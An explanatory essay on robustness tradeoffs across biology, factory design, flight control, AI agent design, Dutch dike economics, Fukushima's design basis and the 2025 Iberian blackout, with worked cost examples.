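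Specialists are common even though generality often sacrifices little performance. *Rapid evolution can select for fitness tradeoffs in fluctuating environments* (McEnany and Good, 2026) uses a mathematical model to suggest one possible reason. In a large population, a mutation that is very useful in current conditions spreads quickly, and its many carriers produce further useful mutations before conditions change. In simulations, such a specialist mutation was sometimes 10 to 100 times as likely to take over as a generalist mutation with the same average benefit. Specialists can therefore take over even where a generalist would do better on average.

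### Stigler's flexible factory

The economist George Stigler described a similar choice for factories in 1939. A factory that will certainly make 100 units a day can use machinery tuned to that output. If demand varies, the owner may prefer a more flexible plant, which has a higher minimum cost per unit but a flatter cost curve. Stigler's flexible plant is a general design, because the owner chooses it in advance and doesn't rebuild it when demand changes.

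For example, suppose making q units in a day costs £500 + 0.05q² in a specialised plant and £100 + 8.2q + 0.01q² in a flexible one. Both have their lowest cost per unit at 100 units a day.

| Units a day | Specialised plant, cost per unit | Flexible plant, cost per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | £11.33 | £10.47 |
| 100 | £10.00 | £10.20 |
| 140 | £10.57 | £10.31 |

An owner who always makes 100 units pays 2% more with the flexible plant. If demand is 60 on half the days and 140 on the rest, average output is still 100, but the specialised plant costs £1,080 a day on average and the flexible one £1,036.

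Which plant is cheaper depends on how much demand varies. If demand averages 100 units a day with a standard deviation of σ, the average daily cost is £1,000 + 0.05σ² for the specialised plant and £1,020 + 0.01σ² for the flexible one. These are equal when 0.04σ² = 20, so the flexible plant is cheaper on average once σ exceeds about 22 units. In general, the break-even variance is the difference between the plants' minimum costs divided by the difference between their σ² coefficients.

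An owner who expects demand to average 100 therefore can't choose a plant from that figure alone. Anything that reduces the spread, such as a warehouse that stores surplus output for busier days, makes the specialised plant more attractive.

### Sensing the condition and adjusting

A third option is to sense the condition and switch designs or settings. The owner of the two delivery drones could check the weather each morning, fly the light one in calm weather or a breeze, and fly the heavy one in a gale. If the three kinds of weather are equally likely, switching delivers an average of 73.3 parcels a day, compared with 63.3 for the light drone alone. The ten extra parcels come from using new information, which an owner with one fixed design doesn't do, and the revenue from them has to cover the cost of the second drone. If gales came on only one day in 100, the gain would be 0.3 parcels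 a day.

Aircraft control systems often adapt by gain scheduling, which changes the strength of their corrections as flight conditions change. Leith and Leithead's *Survey of Gain-Scheduling Analysis & Design* describes the method as widely and successfully used in fields from aerospace to process control, and *Research on gain scheduling* (2000) gives car engines as another early application.

1. Engineers choose a set of operating points, such as combinations of speed and altitude.
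2. At each point, they approximate the aircraft with a linear model and tune a controller for it.
3. In flight, the computer measures the conditions and blends the settings for the nearest points.

Bernhardsson and Åström's *Gain Scheduling* lists Mach number (speed relative to the speed of sound) and dynamic pressure (half the air's density times the square of the speed) among the measurements that can guide the schedule. At a given altitude, dynamic pressure is nine times as high at 300 metres per second as at 100, so moving a control surface by the same angle produces roughly nine times the force. Corrections tuned for the lower speed would be about nine times too strong at the higher one, far outside a gain margin that allows for a factor of two. A schedule can reduce the movement to about a ninth as the aircraft speeds up.

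The schedule can include other conditions, such as the amount of fuel in each tank. *Gain Scheduling Controller for Aircraft with Mass and Inertia Variation* describes such a design for mid-air refuelling, which quickly changes an aircraft's mass and how that mass is distributed. A controller tuned for one fuel load may perform poorly with another.

### What adaptation costs

According to Wang and colleagues, adaptation needs up-to-date knowledge of the conditions, and often extra devices and computing power. Without these, a fixed robust design is the only way to cope with uncertainty. To adapt, the driver in their fog example would measure the visibility and adjust the fog lights.

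Sensors add weight and can fail, and a system can misread the condition. If a system always switches to whichever of the two specialists in Levins's diagram its sensor indicates, its average score equals the sensor's accuracy. On the outward-bulging frontier, the generalist scores 0.71, so switching beats it only if the sensor is right more than 71% of the time. On the inward-bending frontier, the generalist scores only 0.25, so even choosing a specialist by tossing a coin would do better.

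A system can also adapt partially. If the sensor is right 80% of the time and the frontier bulges outward, the best partial adjustment scores 0.97 when the sensor is right and 0.24 when it is wrong, averaging 0.82. Switching completely would average 0.80 and score zero after a wrong reading. Partial adaptation beats the fixed generalist on average whenever the sensor is better than chance, provided that sensing and adjusting don't themselves lower the score.

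Delay further reduces the benefit of adapting, because the system spends some time in the wrong setting after each change. Jang, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive control of time-varying systems with gain-scheduling*, prove that their aircraft controller keeps its errors within bounds, but only if the commands it follows change slowly enough. As in the ski-rental problem, the loss from having to learn the condition depends on how much the owner must commit before learning it.

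Changing a controller's settings can itself cause problems. Conventional schedules can produce abrupt jumps in settings at the boundary between two operating points, which Hassan and Ali try to remove in *Robust Aircraft Performance using Hypersurface Gain Scheduling LQI Controller for Supermaneuverable Aircraft*. Two controllers that are each stable can even make an aircraft unstable if it switches between them at the wrong moments. The textbook chapter *Gain Scheduling* therefore warns that engineers need to analyse a scheduled controller as a system that changes over time, and describes the method as still partly ad hoc.

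Living things face a similar trade-off. *Shaping of microbial phenotypes by trade-offs* describes two bacteria that feed on alanine and glutamate. One grows faster on either food and displaces the other when only one food is present. The slower-growing one adjusts sooner when one food runs out, so the two bacteria can live together when both foods are available. Switching quickly helps only if the food changes often enough.

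A rarely used mode gets little testing. If a machine spends 1% of its time in an emergency mode, 10,000 hours of operation include only 100 hours in that mode. The number of possible switches between modes also grows faster than the number of modes, from six with three modes to 90 with ten. Visher and Boots describe a theory that generalist organisms have a similar problem, because their adaptations to each environment decay as harmful mutations accumulate while they live in another.

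Several of these problems combined in a 2009 accident. Ice blocked the airspeed probes of an Air France A330 over the Atlantic, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight computers switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. The co-pilots stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. French investigators found that the co-pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings.

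### General and specialised AI agents

Designers of AI agents, systems that choose actions in pursuit of a goal, face the same choice. One kind has three separate parts: a world model that predicts what each action would lead to, a reward function that scores the results, and a planner that searches for the best sequence of actions. To give this agent a new goal, a designer only has to replace the reward function. But the search takes a lot of computation. With ten possible actions at each of six steps, there are a million sequences to consider.

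An agent can instead learn in advance which action suits each situation. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* calls this amortised optimisation, because the agent does the calculation once, during training, and reuses the result. Acting then takes little computation, but the learned habits may be useless for a different goal.

Beren (2023), in *Orthogonality is expensive*, argues from this that full generality is too inefficient for a planner. Orthogonality here means keeping goals and intelligence as separate, interchangeable parts. A fully general agent would have to learn and store information irrelevant to its present goal but possibly useful for a future one, and it couldn't use shortcuts that work only for certain tasks. Beren therefore expects practical systems to lie between full separation and full specialisation, as humans do.

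Beren traces the loss of efficiency in general systems to the no-free-lunch theorems, but real tasks have more in common than the full set of possible problems. An agent that learns how doors work can use that knowledge to deliver parcels or clean rooms. Adding another task may therefore reduce efficiency only slightly, much as a code loses little efficiency when it must handle one more source that resembles the others. Beren leaves open how steeply efficiency falls as generality increases, and suggests that the answer will determine whether the future holds one general system, several, or many narrow ones.

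An agent can also combine the two methods. *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, a commentary on the earlier essay, gives the example of AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go. AlphaGo uses learned habits to identify promising moves, and its planner searches mainly among those. Some image classifiers similarly send each picture to one of several specialised sub-networks.

### Saving expensive protection for rare tasks

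A company could apply the same idea to safety by reserving expensive, safer AI systems for rare tasks where a mistake would be catastrophic. The extra money might pay for more checks on each action, or for a model that engineers have examined unusually thoroughly. If only a few tasks need these measures, that greatly weakens the common objection that competitors who skip them will charge less.

If a share f of tasks each use k times the resources of an ordinary task, total resource use rises by f(k − 1). When 1% of tasks use twenty times as much, the total rises by 19%, whereas giving every task the same protection would raise it by 1,900%. If one task in 1,000 used a hundred times as much, the total would rise by just under 10%.

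These figures hold only if the company recognises the dangerous tasks in advance. Suppose 1% of tasks are dangerous, and a filter catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. The company then sends 5.85% of all tasks to the expensive system, and total cost rises by 111% instead of 19%. One dangerous task in ten still goes to the cheap system. Reducing false alarms to 0.5% would cut the increase to about 27%, but the same number of dangerous tasks would get through. Some tasks can't be classified at the start, as when an agent doing routine file maintenance comes across a password for the payment system.

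Companies can make recognition easier by changing how they organise work. Many firms let only a few trusted employees move money, and everyone else must send them a request. A firm could similarly allow only its most carefully tested AI system to make payments or change access rights. The firm would then need to recognise a dangerous action when an agent requested it, which is usually easier than predicting which task will lead to one. This helps less when the harm comes from many steps that each look safe, such as small code changes that together disable a backup.

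## Where further protection stops being worth its cost

Some risk remains whichever conditions a designer decides to cover, and spending more would usually reduce it. The standard economic rule is to add protection until the next unit costs as much as the expected loss it prevents, because any unit after that would cost more than it saves. *Economic Optimization*, a TU Delft textbook chapter, credits the method to the Dutch mathematician David van Dantzig, who used it to calculate how high to build dikes.

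### Van Dantzig's dikes

On 1 February 1953 a storm broke the dikes of the southwestern Netherlands in 67 places, and more than 1,800 people died. Van Dantzig explained in *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* (1956) that until a few decades earlier, engineers had built dikes high enough for the worst flood on record. In 1939 the engineer P. J. Wemelsfelder plotted 50 years of high tides at Hook of Holland and found that the yearly chance of the sea exceeding a given level fell by the same factor with each extra centimetre, with no sign of an upper limit. No dike could be completely safe, so the government had to decide how much risk to accept.

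Suppose it raises a dike by h metres at a cost of k per metre. A flood would destroy property worth V. The yearly chance of a flood is p₀ at the present height, and each added metre multiplies it by e^(−a). After the work, the expected loss each year is therefore p₀V e^(−ah). Van Dantzig treated this as an insurance problem and asked how large a fund, invested at an interest rate r, would pay for these losses forever. The answer is the yearly expected loss divided by r, which makes the total cost

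k h + (p₀V/r) e^(−ah).

Building slightly higher costs k per metre and shrinks the fund by a(p₀V/r) e^(−ah) per metre. These two amounts are equal at

h* = (1/a) ln(a p₀V / (r k)),

and the yearly chance of a flood that remains is

p₀ e^(−ah*) = r k / (aV).

Suppose a metre costs €200 million, the property is worth €10 billion, the interest rate is 2% and the present chance of a flood is 1 in 100 a year. If a is 2.3, each metre makes floods about ten times rarer.

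| Height added | Yearly chance of a flood | Building cost | Fund for future losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 1 in 100 | €0 | €5,000m | €5,000m |
| 1 m | 1 in 1,000 | €200m | €501m | €701m |
| 1.76 m | 1 in 5,750 | €352m | €87m | €439m |
| 2 m | 1 in 10,000 | €400m | €50m | €450m |
| 3 m | 1 in 100,000 | €600m | €5m | €605m |

The best height is about 1.8 metres. The third metre would cost €200 million and prevent only €45 million of losses. Doubling the value of the property, V, adds 0.3 metres, because the best height depends on the logarithm of V. The original chance of a flood, p₀, doesn't appear in the formula for the remaining risk, so a more exposed coast needs a higher dike but ends up with the same chance of a flood as a less exposed one.

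Van Dantzig's full calculation also allowed for growing wealth and for dikes that slowly sink relative to the sea. He knew several inputs only roughly. The dikes of Central Holland protect large parts of the four biggest Dutch cities. With the least favourable realistic value for each uncertain input, they had to withstand a sea level of 6.73 metres instead of 4.25. He thought this combination too pessimistic and suggested about 6 metres. He had also doubled the value of the property to allow for deaths and other losses that have no market price, which adds about 27 centimetres. He thought the authorities should decide the size of this factor.

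### When to build, as well as how high

In *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas*, Eijgenraam (2006) calls van Dantzig's solution "both incomplete and wrong". Van Dantzig's plan raised the dikes once and afterwards only made up for sinking, so each upgrade restored the same chance of a flood. But if the wealth behind a dike grows by 2% a year, it quadruples in 70 years, and the same chance of a flood then means four times the expected loss. Eijgenraam showed that, if building costs stay constant, planners should keep the expected yearly loss within a fixed band, which requires making floods rarer as an area grows richer.

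Each upgrade has a fixed cost, so it is cheaper to raise a dike by a large step every few decades than by a few millimetres every year. The best time to upgrade is when doing so would cut the expected yearly loss by as much as a year's interest on the upgrade's full cost. At 4% interest, an upgrade costing €100 million should wait until it would prevent €4 million of expected loss a year. In a growing area, the lifetime benefits may exceed the cost long before then, so that alone doesn't justify building. If the cost of protecting an area grows faster than the wealth in it, Eijgenraam advises the government to consider abandoning the area.

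With van Dantzig's pessimistic inputs, the corrected model gives an initial increase of 2.36 metres in the height of Central Holland's dikes, close to his 2.48, and later increases of 1.29 metres each, compared with his 0.75. With the growth and sea-level rise of the following 50 years, the initial increase is 2.33 metres. Wealth grew nearly twice as fast as van Dantzig assumed and the sea rose only about a fifth as fast, so his errors almost cancelled out. The 1958 legal standard required an increase of only 1.15 metres at Hook of Holland, which greatly disappointed him.

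In 2008 a second Delta Committee recommended making flood standards ten times stricter in all 53 large protected areas, at an estimated cost of €11.5 billion. In *Economically Efficient Standards to Protect the Netherlands Against Flooding*, Eijgenraam and colleagues (2014) ran an improved model for every area, using construction costs for 652 sections of dike and assuming that each upgrade would cost more than the last. They found that only three regions needed stricter standards: parts of the Rhine and Meuse, southern Flevoland, and some areas near Rotterdam. Along the central Rhine and Meuse, where the legal standard was one flood in 1,250 years, most of the efficient standards were between one in 2,000 and one in 4,000.

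Upgrading the three regions would cost about €3.7 billion, €7.8 billion less than the committee's plan. These upgrades would return at least 5.5% in their first year. The others would return 1% on average, so the researchers advised postponing them. Growth could eventually make some of the postponed upgrades worthwhile, so part of the saving may only be a delay. The standards are also imprecise. If the best estimate of an area's standard was one flood in 2,000 years, the 80% confidence interval could run from one in 1,000 to one in 5,000, mainly because the damage from a flood in 2050 is uncertain.

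The government accepted the main conclusions, and new legal standards took effect in 2017. For most flood defences, according to Westerhof (2019), these standards balance costs against damage and also limit each person's risk of death. The Delta Programme's *Delta Decision* sets this limit at 1 in 100,000 a year, a level of protection that everyone behind the dikes should have by 2050. The economic rule alone would provide no such minimum, so a few remote farmhouses would get little protection because they are worth much less than a dike.

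Most of the main defences don't yet meet the standards, and the estimated cost of the work has risen. NL Times' *Netherlands needs up to €33 billion to shore up flood defenses* (2023) reported an official range of €15.7 billion to €32.9 billion up to 2050, against the €12.6 billion the government had set aside. In September 2026 the delta commissioner, Co Verdaas, said that spending on flood defences, fresh water and climate adaptation had to rise from about 1% of GDP to at least 2%, as Gore-Langton reported in *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns* (2026). These totals cover much more than stricter standards in three regions, so they don't contradict the €3.7 billion estimate. But they do show why the stopping point needs regular recalculation, since higher building costs justify accepting more risk, while a faster rise in sea level justifies building more.

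### When extreme events are less rare

A hazard has a heavy tail if the chance of extreme events falls more slowly than the exponential curve van Dantzig used. He noticed that the highest floods at Hook of Holland were higher than his curve predicted. *Optimal Static Decisions*, a set of lecture slides for CEVE 421/521, describes the 1953 flood as an outlier on his chart. He suspected that a different type of storm caused the worst floods. When his colleagues analysed only storms that followed similar paths, the extra height needed to halve the chance of a flood rose from 21 to 25 centimetres.

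A heavier tail could matter much more than that. Suppose the yearly chance of a flood in the dike example is 0.01/(1 + h)^2.3 instead of 0.01 e^(−2.3h). Both curves start at 1 in 100 and initially fall at the same rate. But on the new curve the first metre makes floods about 5 times rarer, the second 2.5 times and the third 1.9 times, whereas on the old curve each metre makes them ten times rarer.

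| | Exponential tail | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| Best height | 1.76 m | 2.41 m |
| Yearly chance of a flood that remains | 1 in 5,750 | 1 in 1,680 |
| Total cost | €439m | €780m |
| Extra height if the property's value doubles | 0.30 m | 0.80 m |

With the heavy tail, the best dike is higher and costs more, yet the area still has more than three times the risk. But if the property were worth €1 billion instead of €10 billion, the heavy tail would lower the best height from 76 to 70 centimetres, because each further centimetre soon prevents too little loss to justify its cost.

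Planners who wrongly assumed the exponential tail would build 1.76 metres and expect a flood every 5,750 years, when the true interval was about 1,030 years. Their total expected cost would be only 7% above the lowest achievable, so an analyst who looked only at expected cost might see little wrong with the plan.

Van Dantzig pointed out that his method needs the exponential curve to hold only over the short range of heights through which a dike sinks between upgrades. This holds because he treated every flood as a total loss, however high the water. If deeper floods do more damage, the rest of the tail matters too. In Eijgenraam's version of that case, the expected loss is finite only if damage grows more slowly with the water level than the probability falls. Otherwise the economic rule would justify unlimited spending. In practice a flood can't destroy more than an area contains, so the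 result depends heavily on the estimate of that maximum.

### When the odds are unknown

Because extreme floods are rare, a few observations can change their estimated odds. After high water on the Rhine and Meuse in 1993 and 1995, when the authorities evacuated more than 250,000 people, Dutch experts concluded that extreme river flows were more common than they had thought.

Suppose the planners in the dike example, with its exponential tail, know only that the present annual chance of a flood is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. The table shows the height each of three rules gives, and how much more a dike of that height costs than the best dike for the true odds.

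| Rule | Height added | Extra cost if the chance is 1 in 10 | Extra cost if the chance is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected cost, with the two extremes equally likely | 2.47 m | €26m | €256m |
| Lowest worst-case cost | 2.76 m | €0 | €314m |
| Lowest worst-case regret | 2.09 m | €184m | €184m |

The planners may have to make up the probabilities used in the expected-cost rule. The lowest dike is best under the regret rule because €184 million of unnecessary construction counts as much as €184 million of avoidable flood losses. A government that fears disaster more than waste may disagree with that weighting. All three rules assume that the hazard doesn't change in response to the dike, whereas an attacker would adapt to a defense.

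The info-gap method, which Ben-Haim describes in *Info-gap Decision Theory For Engineering Design* (2005), needs neither probabilities nor a range of possible conditions. The designer starts with a best estimate and a requirement, then chooses the design that can tolerate the largest error in the estimate and still meet the requirement. Ben-Haim's first example is a beam fixed at one end. For a given mass, an even taper gives the lowest maximum stress. If the engineer sets that stress as the limit, a load even slightly above the estimate may push the beam past it. Raising the limit by 20% lets the beam carry a load 20% above the estimate. Making the beam 10% heavier would instead let it carry 21% more than the estimate at the original limit.

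For the dike, suppose the chance is estimated at 1 in 100 and the government requires a total cost of at most €600 million. The 1.76-metre dike meets this limit if the true chance is below about 1 in 35. A 2.57-metre dike meets it up to about 1 in 16, and no other height meets it at a higher chance. If the estimate is right, the higher dike costs €87 million more in total. If the government instead insists on the lowest possible cost, €439 million, it leaves no room for error in the estimate.

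The main criticism of the method, which the operations researcher Moshe Sniedovich has made for years, is that it searches outward from the best estimate, so a design that tolerates the largest error around a bad estimate may cope poorly with the true conditions. This is a serious problem because Ben-Haim recommends the method for cases where even the best models may be wrong in ways nobody has imagined. The answer also depends heavily on the requirement: lowering the cost limit from €600 million to €500 million would lower the chosen dike by half a metre, and the method gives no guidance on which limit to set.

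### Losses that nobody can reverse

Van Dantzig questioned using expected loss for a national decision. An insurer can rely on averages because it covers many similar risks, but a country may face too few comparable ones. He also thought losses would rise sharply if a flood left too few resources to reclaim the land, and that in the extreme case the country could cease to exist.

Suppose a company can grow by 10% a year under a plan that has a 1% yearly chance of destroying it, or by 8% under a safe plan. The risky plan has the higher average growth, 8.9%, and after 100 years its average outcome is 2.3 times that of the safe plan. But there is a 63% chance that the company will have been destroyed by then. Someone who owned shares in a thousand such companies might still prefer the risky plan, provided the companies failed independently, but the employees of any one company probably wouldn't.

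In *When robustly tolerable beats precariously optimal*, the philosopher Amanda Askell argues that when failure would be very damaging, something that performs adequately even in unexpectedly bad circumstances can be better than something that performs best in good ones. This is convincing when the sacrifice is small, but it doesn't justify every sacrifice. If survival had infinite value, any reduction in risk, however tiny, would justify unlimited spending, even if the money could have prevented a different disaster.

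Planners can instead give the loss a very large but finite value. In the dike example, multiplying V by 1,000 adds 3 metres to the best height and about €600 million to the building cost. With the heavy tail, it adds 24 metres and nearly €5 billion, even if the cost per metre stays the same. Extreme caution therefore costs much more where each unit of protection reduces the risk only slightly.

### When others bear the loss

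A private owner who applies the economic rule counts only their own share of V. Suppose a factory owner pays for the dike in the original example but owns only a tenth of the property behind it. The best height for the owner is then 0.76 metres, a metre lower than before, which makes the yearly chance of a flood ten times higher, about 1 in 575. The lower dike saves the owner €200 million in construction but increases expected flood losses by €783 million, nine-tenths of which fall on other people.

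Private owners may also use a higher interest rate than the government, which makes future losses count for less. In one of Eijgenraam's examples, raising the rate from 4% to 7% lowers the best standard from one flood in 3,500 years to one in 2,000. But local residents have a reason to ask for too much protection when the national treasury pays for a dike, because they gain from every extra metre and pay almost nothing for it.

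A government can make owners liable for damage, require them to buy insurance, set a minimum standard or build the dike itself. Liability alone works poorly for the largest losses, because a bankrupt company can't pay for the damage it caused. Dutch residents seem to favour public protection. In a survey that Eijgenraam and colleagues used, people valued preventing a death at about €6 million for floods and €2.5 million for road accidents. The researchers think this is because residents have no direct control over flood defences and see them as the government's responsibility.

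A regulator may not know how much an activity could harm others, especially if the technology is new. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2025), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, recommend limiting the amount of the activity and adjusting the limit as evidence arrives, without also taxing use below it. They prove that this gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator assumes the worst about what a company wants and how it learns.

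### Supply chains after 2020

Shortages after the outbreak of COVID-19 raised the question of whether companies had bought too little protection for their supply chains. Suppose a drug company would lose €12 million in a shortage that occurs once in 20 years, and a second supplier, at €1 million a year, would prevent it. The company's expected saving is only €0.6 million a year, so it declines. If patients and hospitals would lose another €50 million in the shortage, the total expected saving is €3.1 million a year, so the second supplier is well worth paying for.

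Some governments have tried to protect supply chains by moving production back home. The OECD's *Supply Chain Resilience Review* (2025) estimated that such policies could reduce world trade by more than 18% and world GDP by more than 5%, and that individual member countries would lose between 3.2% and 13.1% of GDP. According to Global Trade Review's *Reshoring supply chains could shrink global trade by 18%, OECD warns*, Canada and the UK could lose more than 10%, India and China would lose least, and no country in the model would gain.

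Relocation would be extremely expensive insurance. To justify giving up 5% of GDP every year, it would have to prevent expected losses of the same size, such as a disruption that destroyed 10% of GDP every second year. The OECD's model suggests that relocation would instead make GDP less stable in more than half of the economies, probably because a country that makes everything at home is fully exposed to its own strikes, floods and epidemics. If two foreign suppliers each fail independently in 10% of years, both fail in only 1% of years. They are therefore safer than a single domestic supplier that fails in 5% of years, although a pandemic could stop all three.

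The estimates are for a worldwide shift to domestic production, but the economic rule applies to each further step. Making one vaccine or one type of chip at home might cost little and prevent a serious loss. GDP is also a poor measure of some losses, since a cheap medicine can be vital to the people who need it.

The OECD favours adding foreign suppliers, for example in Latin America and Africa for minerals and in India for some medicines. Its *Resilient supply chains* reports that excessive dependence on a few sources of imports was 50% higher in the early 2020s than in the late 1990s, almost entirely because of countries outside the organisation. Companies don't appear to have moved production home on a large scale. In later OECD figures, the domestic share of value added in manufacturing fell in 2021–22 and has since been stable, at 62–65% in member countries.

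## How engineers fix the limits of a design and show that it meets them

Engineers can aim to add protection until the next unit costs more than it saves, but builders need written limits that inspectors can check. Engineers therefore declare an operating envelope, the range of conditions in which they promise the system will work. Outside it, they promise nothing, or only that the system will stop safely. The envelope can be fitted to the job. The X-59's engineers, for example, accepted lower margins for a research aircraft than for one with a long military career.

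### Nuclear plants and the Fukushima tsunami

A nuclear plant's limits come from a list of accidents and natural events. In its glossary, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines a *design-basis accident* as one that a plant must withstand without losing the equipment that protects the public. It defines *beyond design-basis accidents* as those that are possible but that designers did not fully consider because they judged them too unlikely.

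For Fukushima Daiichi, on Japan's north-east coast, the conditions it was designed for included a tsunami. The plant's owner, TEPCO, originally based the tsunami's height on a wave that crossed the Pacific after a 1960 earthquake in Chile. The National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident for Improving Safety* (2014) traces how the estimate changed.

| Date | Basis | Wave height at the plant |
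|---|---|---|
| 1966–72 | The 1960 wave from Chile | 3.1 m |
| 2002 | Simulations based on past earthquakes | 5.7 m |
| 2008 | Trial calculation for a magnitude 8.2 earthquake nearby | up to 10.2 m, reaching 15.7 m on land |
| 2009 | The 2002 method with newer data | 6.1 m |
| 11 March 2011 | The actual tsunami | about 13 m, reaching 15.5 m on land |

The ground around Units 1 to 4 was 10 metres above the reference sea level, so the 2009 estimate seemed to leave almost 4 metres to spare. In 2011 the water there was up to 5.5 metres deep. It flooded basements and ruined pumps, batteries, switchgear and diesel generators, and three reactors melted down within 72 hours.

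TEPCO raised some pumps after the 2002 and 2009 estimates but did not act on the much higher figure from 2008. Its staff told the National Research Council that there was no record of a magnitude 8 earthquake off Fukushima, that government agencies did not expect one, and that the company wanted more surveys of the great tsunami of 869. Researchers had suggested in 2001 that such tsunamis might return every 800 to 1,100 years. If the interval is 1,000 years, a plant that runs for 40 years has about a 4% chance of being hit by one, which is high for an accident this serious.

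At two other plants, the outcome depended on details of the site and equipment. Onagawa was closer to the earthquake and also faced a 13-metre wave, but the main part of its site stood at 14.8 metres and stayed above the wave. The coast nearby sank by more than a metre during the earthquake, so the real margin was probably less than a metre. Water still got into the basement of one reactor building and disabled two emergency generators, but three others kept working. At Fukushima Daini, the wave was about 9 metres high, far above the estimate of 5.2 metres, and flooded part of the site, but one outside power line survived. Workers laid nearly 9 km of temporary cable, replaced damaged pump motors and brought all four reactors to a safe shutdown within four days.

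Preparing a design to survive conditions beyond its limit can therefore be much cheaper than raising the limit. A sea wall to stop a 10-metre wave might have required rebuilding Daiichi's harbour front. The National Research Council lists less disruptive options, such as sealing doorways, raising the generators and keeping spare equipment on higher ground. It adds that these might not have been enough, though they could have given the operators more time. One air-cooled generator at Unit 6 survived and powered Units 5 and 6 until they were safe.

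Daiichi had three layers of protection. According to the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, one set of equipment kept the plant running normally, another corrected faults, and a third controlled accidents. The flood disabled all three at once, so the chance of losing every layer was at least as high as the chance of such a flood. The IAEA also concludes that historical records alone are not enough to set a design basis, because they cover too short a period. Japan's new rules, in force since 2013, require stronger measures against any single cause that could disable all safety functions.

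The eCFR's *Mitigation of beyond-design-basis events*, the current US federal rule, requires nuclear plant operators to plan for losing all alternating-current power and normal access to cooling water at the same time, whatever the cause. They must still be able to cool the fuel, and must arrange outside help to keep doing so indefinitely. A plan that works under those assumptions covers floods, earthquakes and some hazards nobody has listed, without a separate design for each.

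But the emergency equipment has to survive too. The NRC's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019), which turned earlier emergency orders into a general rule, requires plants to protect that equipment only against natural events as severe as those in the original design basis. A pump in a shed that stays dry in the design flood may be under water in a larger one. According to Exchange Monitor's *Divided NRC Approves Post-Fukushima Nuclear Safety Rule*, the commissioners approved the rule by three votes to two, and the dissenters objected that it did not require plants to use newer flood and earthquake data in their mitigation plans. That is a serious omission, given what happened to TEPCO's estimates.

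The boundary of the design basis may soon change. In July 2026 the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* proposed sorting events into design-basis and beyond-design-basis groups, mainly by how often the event that starts each accident occurs. Some events that existing regulations don't name could be excluded from the analysis as not credible. The sorting would be required for new applications and optional for existing plants. The NRC estimates that the full proposal, which includes many other changes, would save the agency and the industry $1.86 billion. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the commission hoped to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early 2027.

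A numerical threshold is easier to check than a judgement about what seems likely, and it works well for faults that occur often enough to count. It is weaker for rare natural events, because a precise threshold does not correct a wrong estimate of the hazard. A Japanese hazard map from 2005 gave a maximum magnitude of about 8 for earthquakes off the coast where a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck in 2011.

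### Power grids and the loss of one component

Grid operators also plan for consequences more than causes. Under the N-1 rule, a grid with N components must keep working within its limits after losing any one of them, such as a power line, a transformer or a large power station. The rule applies whether lightning, a digger or a software fault caused the loss.

The N-2 rule, which covers the loss of any two components, is much more demanding. A town that needs one line when nothing fails needs two under N-1 and three under N-2. The extra capacity is proportionally smaller where many lines share the load, since a city that needs ten lines would need eleven under N-1 and twelve under N-2. Checking also becomes harder, because each combination of losses needs a calculation of how power and voltage would change across the network. A grid with 1,000 components has 1,000 possible single losses,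 499,500 possible pairs and about 166 million groups of three.

Operators mostly avoid this by recovering quickly. After losing a component, they adjust the output of power stations or reroute power until the grid could survive another loss, often within about half an hour. Suppose each of the 1,000 components fails once in ten years, independently of the others. The grid then has 100 failures a year, and about 0.6% of them are followed by another within half an hour, or about one such pair every 1.75 years. If only one pair in 1,000 is dangerous, a dangerous pair occurs about once in 1,750 years. Full N-2 protection would be a very expensive way to remove that risk.

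Failures with a shared cause are far more common than this calculation suggests. One storm can bring down two lines on the same pylons, so operators usually check the loss of both as a separate case. Cases where each failure makes the next more likely are harder to foresee.

This happened in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. According to the trade publication Digital Substation, both countries lost their entire mainland supply in a cascade that lasted about 90 seconds. Portugal needed 12 hours to restore it, and Spain 16. In March 2026, ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, published the official expert panel's conclusions. The panel found many interacting causes, including oscillations, gaps in voltage and reactive power control, and rapid disconnections of power stations in Spain. ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring*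 (2026) reports that the panel called it Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years, and the first caused by excessive voltage.

Reactive power flows back and forth between lines and equipment without doing useful work, but it affects voltage. Lightly loaded lines produce it, which pushes voltage up, and power stations can absorb it to bring voltage down. When a station that is absorbing reactive power disconnects, the voltage rises further. Other stations then reach their own voltage limits and disconnect to protect their equipment, which brings the remaining stations closer to failure.

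Continental Europe keeps reserves for a sudden loss of 3,000 MW of generation, roughly the output of two or three large reactors. An early official timeline put the first disconnections of generation at about 2,200 MW, so the grid had enough spare power to cover them, but it did not have enough control over voltage. Its last resort, automatically disconnecting some customers, was also poorly suited to the problem. Disconnecting customers helps when power is scarce, but it reduces the load on lines, which tends to raise voltage.

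Some critics blamed Spain's dependence on renewable energy. The government and some experts rejected this, and the panel described a "perfect storm" of factors (Maturana and Blackburn, Euronews, 2026). The panel's findings point to how operators and power stations controlled voltage. Wind and solar plants can help control voltage if they have suitable equipment and the rules require them to use it, so the share of renewable energy alone is a poor measure of the risk.

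Two days after the blackout, Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, began keeping more conventional power stations running, mainly gas-fired ones, because they can steady the voltage. It calls this policy "reinforced operation". Red Eléctrica (2025) put the extra cost at €422 million from May to October 2025, or 2.34% of the electricity system's total costs. In October, the policy added about 3 cents a day to the bill of a household using 300 kWh a month.

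The consultancy PwC found that average monthly spending on all adjustments for grid constraints was 55% higher in May to December 2025 than a year earlier. Both figures can be true, because a large rise in one category can be a small share of the total bill. Red Eléctrica objects to direct comparisons with 2024, though it has an interest in making the cost look small.

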